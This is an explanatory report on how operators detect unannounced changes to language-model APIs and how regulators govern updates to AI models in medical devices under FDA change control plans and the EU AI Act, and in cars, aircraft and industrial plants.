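The simplest check is to regularly send the model the same test inputs and compare the results. The hospital could use 300 invented notes with known correct medicine lists, including some that contain dangerous drug combinations. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends testing every update on a permanent set like this and on a fresh set that reflects new conditions. It also suggests counting how often the whole system takes a different kind of action, such as answering when it used to refer the case to a person. This count would miss a wrong dose in a list that still looked normal, so the hospital has to score the content of the lists too.

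The operator should keep its test cases and saved results outside the supplier's systems. OpenAI scheduled its tool for running such tests to shut down on 30 November 2026.

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so one changed answer is weak evidence that the model has changed. The operator can collect many answers at two different times and compare them statistically. *You've Changed* (2025) does this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions of a measurement, such as sentence length. The method can also detect a change in the proportions when a service uses a mix of models. The paper suggests that developers share the cost of collecting answers through community-run observatories.

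Token probabilities provide much more information per request. A token is a word or part of a word, and before choosing one, the model calculates a probability for each possible token. Some APIs report the most likely ones. The method that Chauvin and colleagues used to monitor the 189 services works like this:

1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the logarithms of the reported probabilities. Repeat this ten times, because the numbers vary slightly.
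2. Do the same later, and calculate how far each token's average has moved.
3. Mix the two sets of results, split them at random many times, and count how often chance produces a difference at least as large.

The test used 290 altered copies of five small models, with changes ranging from a single step of fine-tuning to the removal of all the weights. In the next table, AUROC measures how well each method separates changed models from unchanged ones, and the costs assume hourly requests at GPT-4.1's prices.

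| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ask 100 algebra questions and compare accuracy | 0.878 | $332 |
| Compare the wording of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Compare the probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The cost difference is more certain than the accuracy difference, because the confidence intervals for 0.915 and 0.878 overlap. Token probabilities were clearly better at detecting very small changes, except for a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which all three methods detected poorly. The $0.14 a year covers one request an hour, so a full set of ten takes ten hours to collect. Ten requests an hour would cost only about $1.40 a year.

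The operator also has to control false alarms. A test run every hour at the 5% significance level would raise about one false alarm a day, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. Because extra samples cost so little, the operator can use a much stricter significance level.

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported token probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore developed a method that needs only the output. It looks for "border inputs", for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

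The method uses temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. If two tokens have equal scores, the model picks each half the time. Suppose an update raises one score by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the model picks that token 1/(1 + e^(−0.02)), or 50.5%, of the time, which is hard to distinguish from half. At a temperature of 0.01, it picks that token 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%, of the time, and a few dozen requests would reveal the change.

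The software finds border inputs by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those whose outputs vary. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services tested. The method detected changes about as well as the token-probability method and cost a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only outputs. Chauvin and colleagues also tried it on 131 live services and found border inputs for most of them.

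Some newer models support neither method. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not report token probabilities or let customers set the temperature, and Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Operators of products that use these models have to compare ordinary answers, which costs more and is less sensitive to small changes.

Intermittent faults are difficult to detect with any of these methods. When Anthropic's router was misdirecting 0.8% of requests, an operator that sent 100 independent test inputs would have had a 45% chance (0.992¹⁰⁰) of missing the fault. If one input had been misdirected, a bad answer would have looked like ordinary variation. The hospital would be more likely to notice such a fault if it recorded every correction its pharmacists made and watched for a rise.

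When the hourly check detects a change, the hospital can run its 300 notes through the model to find out whether the change matters before relying on more lists. If the results have got worse, the hospital can switch to another supplier's model, provided it has already tested that model on the same notes. Otherwise, staff have to write the lists by hand until the supplier fixes the problem.

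## Medical devices: authorising updates in advance

A hospital that uses a supplier's language model may learn of an update only when the answers change. By contrast, a manufacturer that sells a medical device in the United States normally needs the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to ask for that permission before the new version exists.

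### Why US law created these plans

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This works for a hip implant, but the maker of an AI model may want to retrain it every few months. Without a plan, each significant change needs a new submission. Its form depends on how the device reached the market:

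- Premarket approval (PMA) is the route for the highest-risk devices. A change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplement to the approval.
- In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. A significant change needs a new 510(k).
- The De Novo route is for lower-risk devices of a new kind, which have no predicate.

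In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Manufacturers no longer need a PMA supplement or new 510(k) for a change that follows a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA can also authorise plans through the De Novo route. The FDA had proposed the idea in 2019 and accepted some plans before the law changed, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). FDA staff stressed in a webinar for manufacturers, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional.

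Section 515C also requires a competitor that uses the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA authorised, without any changes made later under the plan. Otherwise bio-creep, the gradual decline caused by many small losses, could pass from one company's device to another's. The modified version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

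The current edition of the FDA's guidance on plans for AI devices dates from August 2025 and keeps the main structure of the December 2024 edition. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes the same three parts, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) mentions a decision flowchart and example scenarios, which the earlier edition also had.

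The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. However, according to the FDA's 2024 text, significant changes that depart from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency could seize it or seek an injunction.

### The changes a plan can include

The first part of a plan is the description of modifications. The FDA gives three types of change that may be suitable:

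| Type of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Performance | Retraining on new data of the same kind, from the same patient population |
| Inputs | Accepting images from another make of scanner, or adding the patient's age |
| Use | Authorising the device for a specific subgroup of its original patients, after retraining on more data about them |

Every change has to keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers limit the changes to a small number that are specific and testable. For example, reviewers can assess "retrain the model to raise sensitivity from 85% to 90% without lowering specificity", but "improve the algorithm" would be too vague. For each change, the manufacturer gives a reason and states whether it will install the update automatically or manually, whether it will do so at every site or only some, and how often.

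To add another change later, the manufacturer generally has to submit the revised plan for review, along with the device. If the FDA and the manufacturer cannot agree on a plan during the original review, the manufacturer can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised.

### The modification protocol

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install each change. It has four components, and an appendix to the FDA's 2024 text lists detailed questions about each.

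**Data management** covers where new cases will come from and who will decide the right answers. If clinicians decide them, the FDA asks how many there will be, what qualifications they have, what information they will see and how they will settle disagreements. Developers must not have access to the test data while building the new version. If they plan to reuse the test data, they have to explain how they will avoid learning too much about it, the problem that Feng, Pennello and colleagues simulated. The FDA also asks how newer cases will supplement or replace old ones, and how the manufacturer will detect tampering with the data.

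**Retraining** covers which parts of the model may change, why, and what will trigger retraining. A change to the network's structure, such as adding layers, needs its own justification. If only part of the model will change, the manufacturer must explain how it will protect the other functions.

**Performance evaluation** covers the acceptance criteria, statistical tests and number of test cases. The manufacturer compares the candidate with both the original device and the latest version. It also checks specifications that the update was not meant to change, and whether a gain in sensitivity came with too large a drop in specificity. The FDA asks for results on high-risk subgroups and unusually difficult cases. If the software controls hardware, the tests must include the hardware. The manufacturer must also promise in the plan not to install a change with an unresolved failure.

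**Update procedures** cover installation and what follows. The FDA asks how staff will confirm that alarms and other critical safety features still work, and whether users can read the new labelling first or refuse the update. It also asks how users will see which version produced an output, and whether the manufacturer will rerun the new model on earlier patients' data and tell those patients about important differences. This would matter to someone whose old scan now suggests cancer. The manufacturer also describes how it will monitor the updated device and when it would return to an earlier version.

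The FDA sets no general minimum number of test cases and no maximum tolerance. One figure could hardly suit both a fever thermometer and a cancer detector. But two manufacturers could follow the same guidance and propose very different levels of protection, so much depends on the FDA's reviewers. A hospital would therefore learn more from a plan's acceptance criteria than from the fact that the FDA authorised it.

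### Linking each change to its tests

The FDA recommends a traceability table, with one row for each planned change and one column for each component of the protocol. Its blank example has three changes that share some methods. The next table is a completed example for another of the FDA's hypothetical devices, software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The details of the methods are invented.

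| Planned change | Data | Retraining | Performance evaluation | Update procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect more misplaced tubes | New X-rays, each labelled by three radiologists | Same network, new weights | Sensitivity rises to the target and specificity stays within its tolerance | Install overnight and publish the new figures |
| Support more X-ray machines | X-rays from the new machines, labelled the same way | None | Performance is equivalent to that on the original machines | Add the machines to the labelling |

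An empty cell would show that the manufacturer had planned a change without deciding how to test or install it. The table can't show whether a test is good enough, so reviewers still have to read the method behind each cell.

The third part of the plan, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of the changes. The manufacturer compares the original device with versions that each include only one change, then considers how the changes interact and what their combined effect is. Suppose two changes to the feeding tube software each make it flag somewhat more images. Either change might be harmless alone, but if together they raise the share of flagged images from 1 in 10 to 1 in 3, an image showing a danger to the patient could wait behind many others with the same flag.

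### A permitted change and one that needs a new submission

Another of the FDA's hypothetical devices recommends ventilator settings, which a healthcare provider then enters. When the manufacturer first applied, it had too little data on patients with a particular condition. Its plan therefore includes retraining the model for those patients, to make the recommended settings less variable at individual sites.

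In the permitted case, the manufacturer collects the data, retrains the model and tests it with the methods in the protocol. The tests cover patients' outcomes and harm from inaccurate settings, and the new version meets the limits for both. The manufacturer needs no new submission, but it updates the labelling, installs the model only at the intended sites and documents the change.

In the other case, the manufacturer makes the same planned change but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding which answers are right). It then needs a new submission, even though the plan includes the change.

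A new reference standard can change a test's result even when the model stays the same. Suppose the original test compared the model's settings with those chosen by a panel of three specialists, and the new test compares them with the settings the ward used. A model that reproduced the ward's usual settings, including its mistakes, would score well on the new test. But the FDA authorised the change together with a particular way of checking it, and that check has not been done.

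### The FDA's position on automatic updates

The FDA will consider plans in which software installs updates automatically. It says these devices have "an additional degree of complexity" and that its decision will depend on the device's benefits and risks, the proposed changes and its own experience with such plans. It suggests that manufacturers set limits on automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before applying.

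Boundaries are most useful when the manufacturer can test everything inside them. For example, the ward monitor described earlier sounds an alarm at a score of 60. A plan could let software set that threshold to any whole number from 55 to 65, and the manufacturer could test all 11 settings in advance. Automatic retraining can produce far too many possible models to test this way, so the boundary would have to be a test that each candidate must pass, or a mathematical guarantee of the kind in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. So far, that kind of guarantee works mainly when most of a large network stays fixed.

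None of the FDA's six hypothetical devices has software that approves its own updates. In the 2024 text, the FDA reminds manufacturers that the quality rules then in force required them to review and approve design changes and to document the approval. The FDA does not explain how this would work for an update that no person looks at. One possible reading is that people approve the update rule once and the software records each use of it, but a manufacturer would need to settle this with the FDA beforehand. New quality rules, based on the international standard ISO 13485, took effect in February 2026, and the FDA considers their requirements substantially similar to the earlier ones.

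*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies* warns that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of a model. A device maker that builds on a supplier's language model would therefore have to specify in its plan what could change and how it would test each replacement. Writing "install the supplier's latest version" would not be enough.

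### An update made under a plan

The Fibresolve software analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious scarring of the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a PCCP. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe the first update, which they developed under that plan.

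Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out), and combines the two networks' results. If any of those facts is missing, the software uses version 1. The developers tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Specialists had established the patients' diagnoses, usually with the help of a tissue sample.

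| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The versions disagreed on 10 patients. Version 2 was right about six more patients overall, so it must have corrected eight errors and introduced two. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a p-value of 1.00 for the difference between the versions, but this seems to compare how often each gave a positive result, which was 63 times for both. Comparing their errors instead gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the improvement could be due to chance, as the developers acknowledge.

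The plan required version 2 to meet the original sensitivity and specificity targets and to be non-inferior to version 1 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. That is generous for a model that finds 41% of cases, because a drop to just over 31% would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to identify. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so version 2 would also have passed with a tolerance of two points.

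The choice of test patients is a bigger weakness. The developers kept these 300 patients out of the training data but had already used them to validate version 1, and they acknowledge that this was not a new independent validation. The cases also date from 2005 to 2018, so they are weak evidence of how the update performs on today's scanners and patients. The subgroups were too small for firm conclusions. Among patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions found only 11.8% of cases.

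This was a manual update under the FDA's definition, because people designed and evaluated it. The company did not need to make a new submission because of the plan, and the comparison is good evidence that version 2 is not much worse on these patients. Reserving a few hundred recent cases to test the next update would make the evidence for that update much stronger.

### How many devices have a plan

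Few manufacturers use these plans. In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024 alone, when 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) had plans. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. If both studies counted plans the same way, only 15 of the 43 could date from late 2023 and all of 2025, which would be odd because the FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024. The studies probably identified devices or plans differently, but both show that most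 AI devices have no plan.

Eglovitch's account does not divide the 43 plans by type of change or show whether any of them allows automatic updating. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after release, reports that manufacturers generally lock their models once the FDA has authorised them, and that even a change within a plan needs controlled validation. Automatic retraining and installation therefore seem rare among authorised devices, if they happen at all.

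Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices. They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience does not seem to be the main obstacle. They conclude that the barriers are still unidentified. Some manufacturers may not need a plan, because they do not intend to change the model or expect only minor changes, which they can document without a new submission.

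### Criticisms and replies

A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can foresee, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* argues that makers of innovative devices often cannot predict what they will need to change. The restriction is deliberate, since reviewers cannot judge a change that nobody has described. However, the manufacturer has to foresee only the kind of change, not the event that makes it necessary. A plan could permit retraining whenever measured drift passes a limit, whether the cause is new scanner software or a new mix of patients. It would not help a manufacturer that discovers it needs a completely different type of input.

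Supporters of advance authorisation reply that going without it would be worse. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements that would help patients.

Another criticism is that public documents can omit important details of the plans. The FDA recommends that these documents summarise the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. Dabek and colleagues found that 90% of the plans had a public list of changes, but only 83% reported a protocol, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Even a reported protocol may lack useful detail. A hospital could learn that the manufacturer will "validate performance" but not how many extra missed cases the manufacturer would accept.

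The plans themselves may still be complete, because the FDA reviews the whole plan and manufacturers can leave trade secrets out of the public version. But Fibresolve's developers published their 10-point tolerance while keeping the details of their network private. Other companies could do the same, so that hospitals would know how much worse an update could be and still pass.

The most serious criticism is that too little happens after release. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event. AdvaMed, the medical device industry's trade association, stresses in its *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025) that AI devices must already follow the rules for all medical devices, including those on adverse event reporting and quality systems. Those rules are useful when a device injures someone or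 breaks down, but they would probably have missed the early decline of the sepsis model that Kopanitsa followed, whose risk estimates became less accurate without any obvious malfunction.

Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) proposes concentrating extra surveillance on AI devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm, and relying on existing safety processes for the others. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but regulators would have to define "unpredictable" carefully. Kopanitsa's four locked models still got worse, so regulators should not exempt a model from extra surveillance just because it gives the same answer to the same input.

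A PCCP can require better monitoring. Under section 515C, the FDA may require the manufacturer to give notice if a device does not work as intended under its PCCP. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should also provide a monitoring plan or explain why it needs no extra monitoring. But these safeguards apply only to devices with a PCCP, and most AI devices do not have one.

### The UK and Canada

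The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published five joint principles for these plans in 2023. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed for the device's whole life. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* adds that the planned changes must be clearly defined and verifiable. A manufacturer could therefore use much the same description of changes and tests in all three countries.

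The principles do not themselves authorise any update. Under guidance Health Canada published in February 2025, a manufacturer can include a plan in its licence application. The UK's 2002 device regulations did not provide for such plans when the MHRA signed the principles. Al-Faruque reports that in August 2026 the IMDRF finalised a document on how regulators can adopt these plans and what manufacturers should put in them. The document may bring national rules closer together.

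Until then, FDA authorisation of a plan does not allow a manufacturer to install the same update in Toronto or London. The manufacturer may have to support two versions of the device for a time, monitoring both and keeping their results separate. Otherwise, it may have to hold the update back until every regulator has agreed, which leaves American patients with the older model even though the new one has passed its tests.

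## Updates under European law and in vehicles, aircraft and industrial plants

A manufacturer with an FDA-authorised PCCP must still satisfy European law before installing the same update in the EU. Makers of cars, aircraft and factory controllers follow other rules. All these rules differ on which updates need new approval, who decides that, and whether a model may change itself while in use.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

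The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) puts its strictest product duties on high-risk systems. These include many AI medical devices and AI safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider, usually the developer, must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight, cybersecurity and other matters.

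An update needs a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Ferrario and Hatherley sort common updates by this test, and the next table applies their categories to the ward monitor from the earlier examples.

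| Update to the ward monitor | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining that the first assessment described, with sensitivity inside the described range | No new assessment |
| The same retraining, but sensitivity falls below the range and the monitor no longer meets its accuracy requirement | New assessment before release |
| Alarms that now predict instability before it begins | New assessment if this changes the intended purpose |
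| A new version of the library that runs the model | A record in the technical documentation, and a new assessment only if compliance is affected |

A high-risk model may also keep learning in use. Under Article 43(4), changes to such a system do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The description must cover the changes, their effect on performance, and how the provider will keep the system compliant. This arrangement is similar to a PCCP and, like the FDA's guidance, the act does not set the number of test cases or the tolerance. A provider that describes a wider range of acceptable performance therefore has more room to let the model's performance decline.

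The provider makes the first decision about whether a change is substantial. For a safety component in an electricity network, the provider also does the whole assessment itself. For many medical devices, a notified body does the assessment. These bodies are independent organisations, often private companies, that governments designate to check products.

A hospital can become the provider if it substantially modifies a system, for example by retraining it locally in a way the original provider had not planned. In that case, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the act, requires the original provider to give the hospital enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. Suppliers of AI models built into high-risk systems must also agree in writing on what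 information and technical access they will provide. A device maker could use that agreement to require notice of every model update, which would help with the unannounced changes described earlier.

Under Article 15(4), developers of systems that keep learning must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any feedback loops that remain. The article does not prescribe a method. For the ward monitor, the record of alarms and staff responses described earlier would be a sensible start.

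Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, so that they can check whether it still complies. This matters most for a system that changes within limits set years earlier, because the patients it serves may have changed since then.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The 2026 amendment postponed most of these requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force in July, days before the duties for high-risk systems were due to start.

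| Duties | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025, with two additions on 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the act, such as safety components in electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

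As of December 2026, the act does not yet oblige makers of high-risk systems to meet its requirements on accuracy, data or feedback loops. Articles 43 and 72 are outside the postponed sections, but they concern high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is postponed, so they do not yet apply to any system. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which leaves providers of the listed uses three months to act on it.

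An update can also bring an older system under the act. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly after that date, all the duties apply, including the conformity assessment. According to the original act, "significant change" here means much the same as "substantial modification". But an older system has not been assessed under the act, so its provider has no list of planned changes to rely on.

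The exemption spares manufacturers from doing a lot of paperwork at once, but it also gives them a reason to leave old models unchanged. A hospital could end up with a sepsis model that has drifted for three years because retraining it would trigger a full assessment. Regulators should therefore monitor the performance of exempt systems.

### Retrained medical devices in the EU

Regulation 2017/745 governs medical devices whether or not the AI Act also applies. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate from a notified body, and the manufacturer must tell that body about planned substantial changes. For the highest-risk devices, the body must approve any change that could affect safety or performance before the manufacturer makes it.

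The regulation does not mention retraining, but its rules on device identifiers cover modified software. Software needs a new device identifier if a modification changes its original performance, its safety or intended use, or the interpretation of its data. The regulation gives new or modified algorithms as an example. Bug fixes and security patches need only a new production identifier, which is like a new batch number. If retraining raises a model's sensitivity from 75% to 80%, its performance has changed, so the manufacturer seems to need a new device identifier even though the network has the same structure. The manufacturer must still determine separately whether the notified body has to review the change, because a new identifier is not an approval.

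The regulation doesn't ban models that learn in use, but in practice notified bodies make them hard to certify. According to a 2024 questionnaire on AI devices from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, continuously learning devices generally can't be certified unless the manufacturer can keep them within the limits it has validated. This condition is close to the AI Act's exemption for changes determined in advance, so the two laws may turn out to be compatible.

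For now, a device maker is subject to both the AI Act and device law. The 2026 amendment allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection, and the Commission must set out those limits by August 2027. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed a reform of the device rules that would introduce change plans similar to the FDA's.

### Cars and UN Regulation No. 156

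In much of the world, a carmaker needs type approval, in which an authority approves a sample vehicle and the manufacturer builds others to match. Software updates undermine this because a car updated after sale may no longer match the approved sample. *UN Regulation No. 156*, in force since January 2021, is the main response, and the European Union has added it to its own type-approval requirements.

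The authority first certifies the manufacturer's software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. The certificate lasts up to three years. The authority may check compliance at any time and may withdraw the certificate. The authority or its testing service also tests a vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has done what its documents describe.

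The manufacturer must then determine for itself whether each update affects an approved system, adds or changes a function, or invalidates earlier test results. If the update affects an approval, the manufacturer needs an extension or a new approval. Otherwise it can release the update without asking for permission, but it must record the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, the vehicles it is meant for, and that it passed verification and validation.

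The manufacturer can link each set of approved software to its approval with an identifier called an RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of the regulation concerned. An RXSWIN for steering, for example, covers the software that matters to the steering approval. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions behind each RXSWIN, with hashes or similar data for checking them, and an inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port. The RXSWIN has to change only if an update leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars with the same RXSWIN may therefore run different versions of a pedestrian detector, and an investigator would need the register to tell them apart.

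For updates over the air, the regulation adds these conditions:

- If installation fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.
- The car must have enough power to finish the update and, if necessary, to recover from it.
- If installing while driving could be dangerous, the manufacturer must make sure nobody can drive the car until it is done.
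- If the update needs a skilled task, such as recalibrating a sensor, it can proceed only when a person with that skill is present or in control of the process.
- The manufacturer must be able to tell the user beforehand what the update is for, what it changes and how long it will take, and afterwards whether it worked.

The user has a right to be informed about an update but not to refuse it. The definition of "vehicle user" also includes employees of a fleet manager or of the manufacturer, so a robotaxi company could meet this requirement by informing its own staff.

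These conditions protect well against a failed installation but do very little to prevent the release of a faulty model. Tesla's October 2021 release installed successfully and then caused false braking, which the recovery requirement would not have prevented. The regulation requires appropriate verification and validation, but it doesn't set a tolerance, specify subgroups to test or require a comparison with the current model. Any such requirements have to come from the regulations on braking, steering or automated driving, or from the manufacturer.

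The regulation also does not address a model that adjusts its own weights on the road. It defines an update as a package used to upgrade software, and such a model receives no package. But if the manufacturer's register contains a hash of the weights, the first adjustment would make the car's software differ from the registered version. The manufacturer would have trouble reconciling this with its duty to be able to check that the two match.

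At a UN meeting in November 2025, countries adopted a new series of amendments to the regulation by 42 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*). According to an interpretation paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the amended text requires an RXSWIN for every approval that the manufacturer assesses when it updates registered vehicles, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also lists proposals to add software identification to the regulations on braking, steering and driver assistance. These proposals would let a manufacturer obtain separate approvals for software in new cars and in cars already on the road.

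Countries also disagree about which authority should decide. Germany reported a case in which one authority certified the manufacturer's update system and another approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. It proposed that the same authority do both. The UK replied that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that work with several authorities, and suggested better exchange of information as a first step. A good argument for Germany's proposal is that an authority that has never examined the update procedures is poorly placed to judge the resulting updates.

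In June 2026 the same UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative said in March that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Waymo's release criteria work in a similar way. This approach suits driving software that changes often, but it depends heavily on the skill of the people who review the safety case.

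The United States has no type approval for road vehicles. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no authority checks an update in advance. The road safety regulator usually acts after a fault appears, through a recall.

### China's approval and filing rules

China combines government approval with compulsory filing. In a 2022 notice, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) divided over-the-air updates into groups:

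- If an update doesn't affect safety, energy use, emissions or theft protection, the manufacturer files it and can then release it.
- If it does affect one of these, the manufacturer also submits evidence that the car still meets the rules. If it changes technical parameters in the car's approval, the manufacturer must amend the approval first.
- If it concerns automated driving at level 3 or above, where the car drives itself at least some of the time, MIIT must approve it.

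A joint notice from MIIT and the market regulator in February 2025 tightened this system. It forbids manufacturers from releasing updates they have not filed and from using updates to hide defects. A manufacturer that repairs a defect over the air must file a recall plan with the market regulator. In 2021, Tesla repaired nearly all the cars before it filed its recall report, which would be hard to do under these rules.

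China's mandatory standard GB 44496-2024 has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like the UN regulation, it requires an update management system and software identification. It also requires that people in the car be able to unlock the doors during an update.

Filing gives the Chinese government a record of every update, whereas under the UN system the manufacturer keeps the record until an authority requests it. Filing also delays urgent fixes. Neither notice specifically covers models that change themselves, and such models would fit poorly into the filing system because the manufacturer must describe each update before releasing it.

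### Aircraft

Aviation authorities treat any new software version as a change to the aircraft's approved design. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or other qualities that affect airworthiness, and major otherwise. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve major changes. In Europe, a company with the right authorisation can approve its own minor changes. Retraining a model that helps pilots avoid collisions would almost certainly be a major change.

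Neither EASA nor the FAA has yet offered a route to approval for models that learn in operation. EASA's concept paper on machine learning (issue 2, 2024) covers only models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval. EASA turned much of this work into a formal proposal in November 2025. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed after release, from "learning AI", which continues to change, and begins with learned AI.

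EASA's paper also indicates what a developer would have to show again after retraining. Its process, called learning assurance, covers the data, the training and the finished software. For a retrained runway detector, the developer would need evidence that:

1. the new images are correct and represent the conditions in which the aircraft will use the detector
2. the retrained model performs well on images it has not seen, and small changes in the input do not upset it
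3. the version converted for the aircraft's computer behaves like the version the developers trained
4. the complete system still meets its safety requirements

Evidence about unchanged parts, such as the camera, could remain valid if an impact analysis supports this. As with the impact analyses described earlier, that saves little testing of the model itself.

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to take the act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Those rules could eventually limit learning in use, but aviation authorities would remain responsible for approval.

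### Industrial plants and electricity grids

Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment such as valves, turbines and substations. In December 2025, the American agency CISA, Australia's ACSC and partner agencies in several other countries published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

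The agencies advise operators to test AI away from the live plant first, watch for drift, keep people responsible for decisions that affect safety, and make sure the plant can continue or stop safely if the AI fails. They also want vendors to disclose AI inside their products, since operators can't test updates to a model if they don't know it's there. They warn strongly against letting language models make safety decisions. The document sets no pass mark for a retrained model, so an operator would have to derive one from its own hazard analysis.

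Functional safety standards are more specific about changes. IEC 61511, for chemical plants and similar sites, covers systems that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. Before anyone modifies such a system, the operator has to analyse the effect on safety and authorise the change. If the change could affect safety, engineers return to the earliest stage of work it affects and repeat every stage from there. For a retrained model, that could mean going back to the training data.

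The more general standard, IEC 61508, has four levels of required reliability. At levels 2 to 4, its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults and against systems that reconfigure themselves. This makes a self-changing model hard to justify in a safety function. Engineers can still use one for other purposes, such as saving energy, if a separate fixed system shuts the plant down when temperature or pressure passes a limit. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, discusses such arrangements but sets no requirements. The standards are compulsory only if a law, regulator or contract requires them.

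American workplace safety law requires sites with large quantities of hazardous chemicals to have a written procedure for any change except a like-for-like replacement. The employer has to assess the effect on safety, authorise the change, and inform and train the affected workers before start-up. The requirement probably covers a retrained controller, which is hardly a like-for-like replacement.

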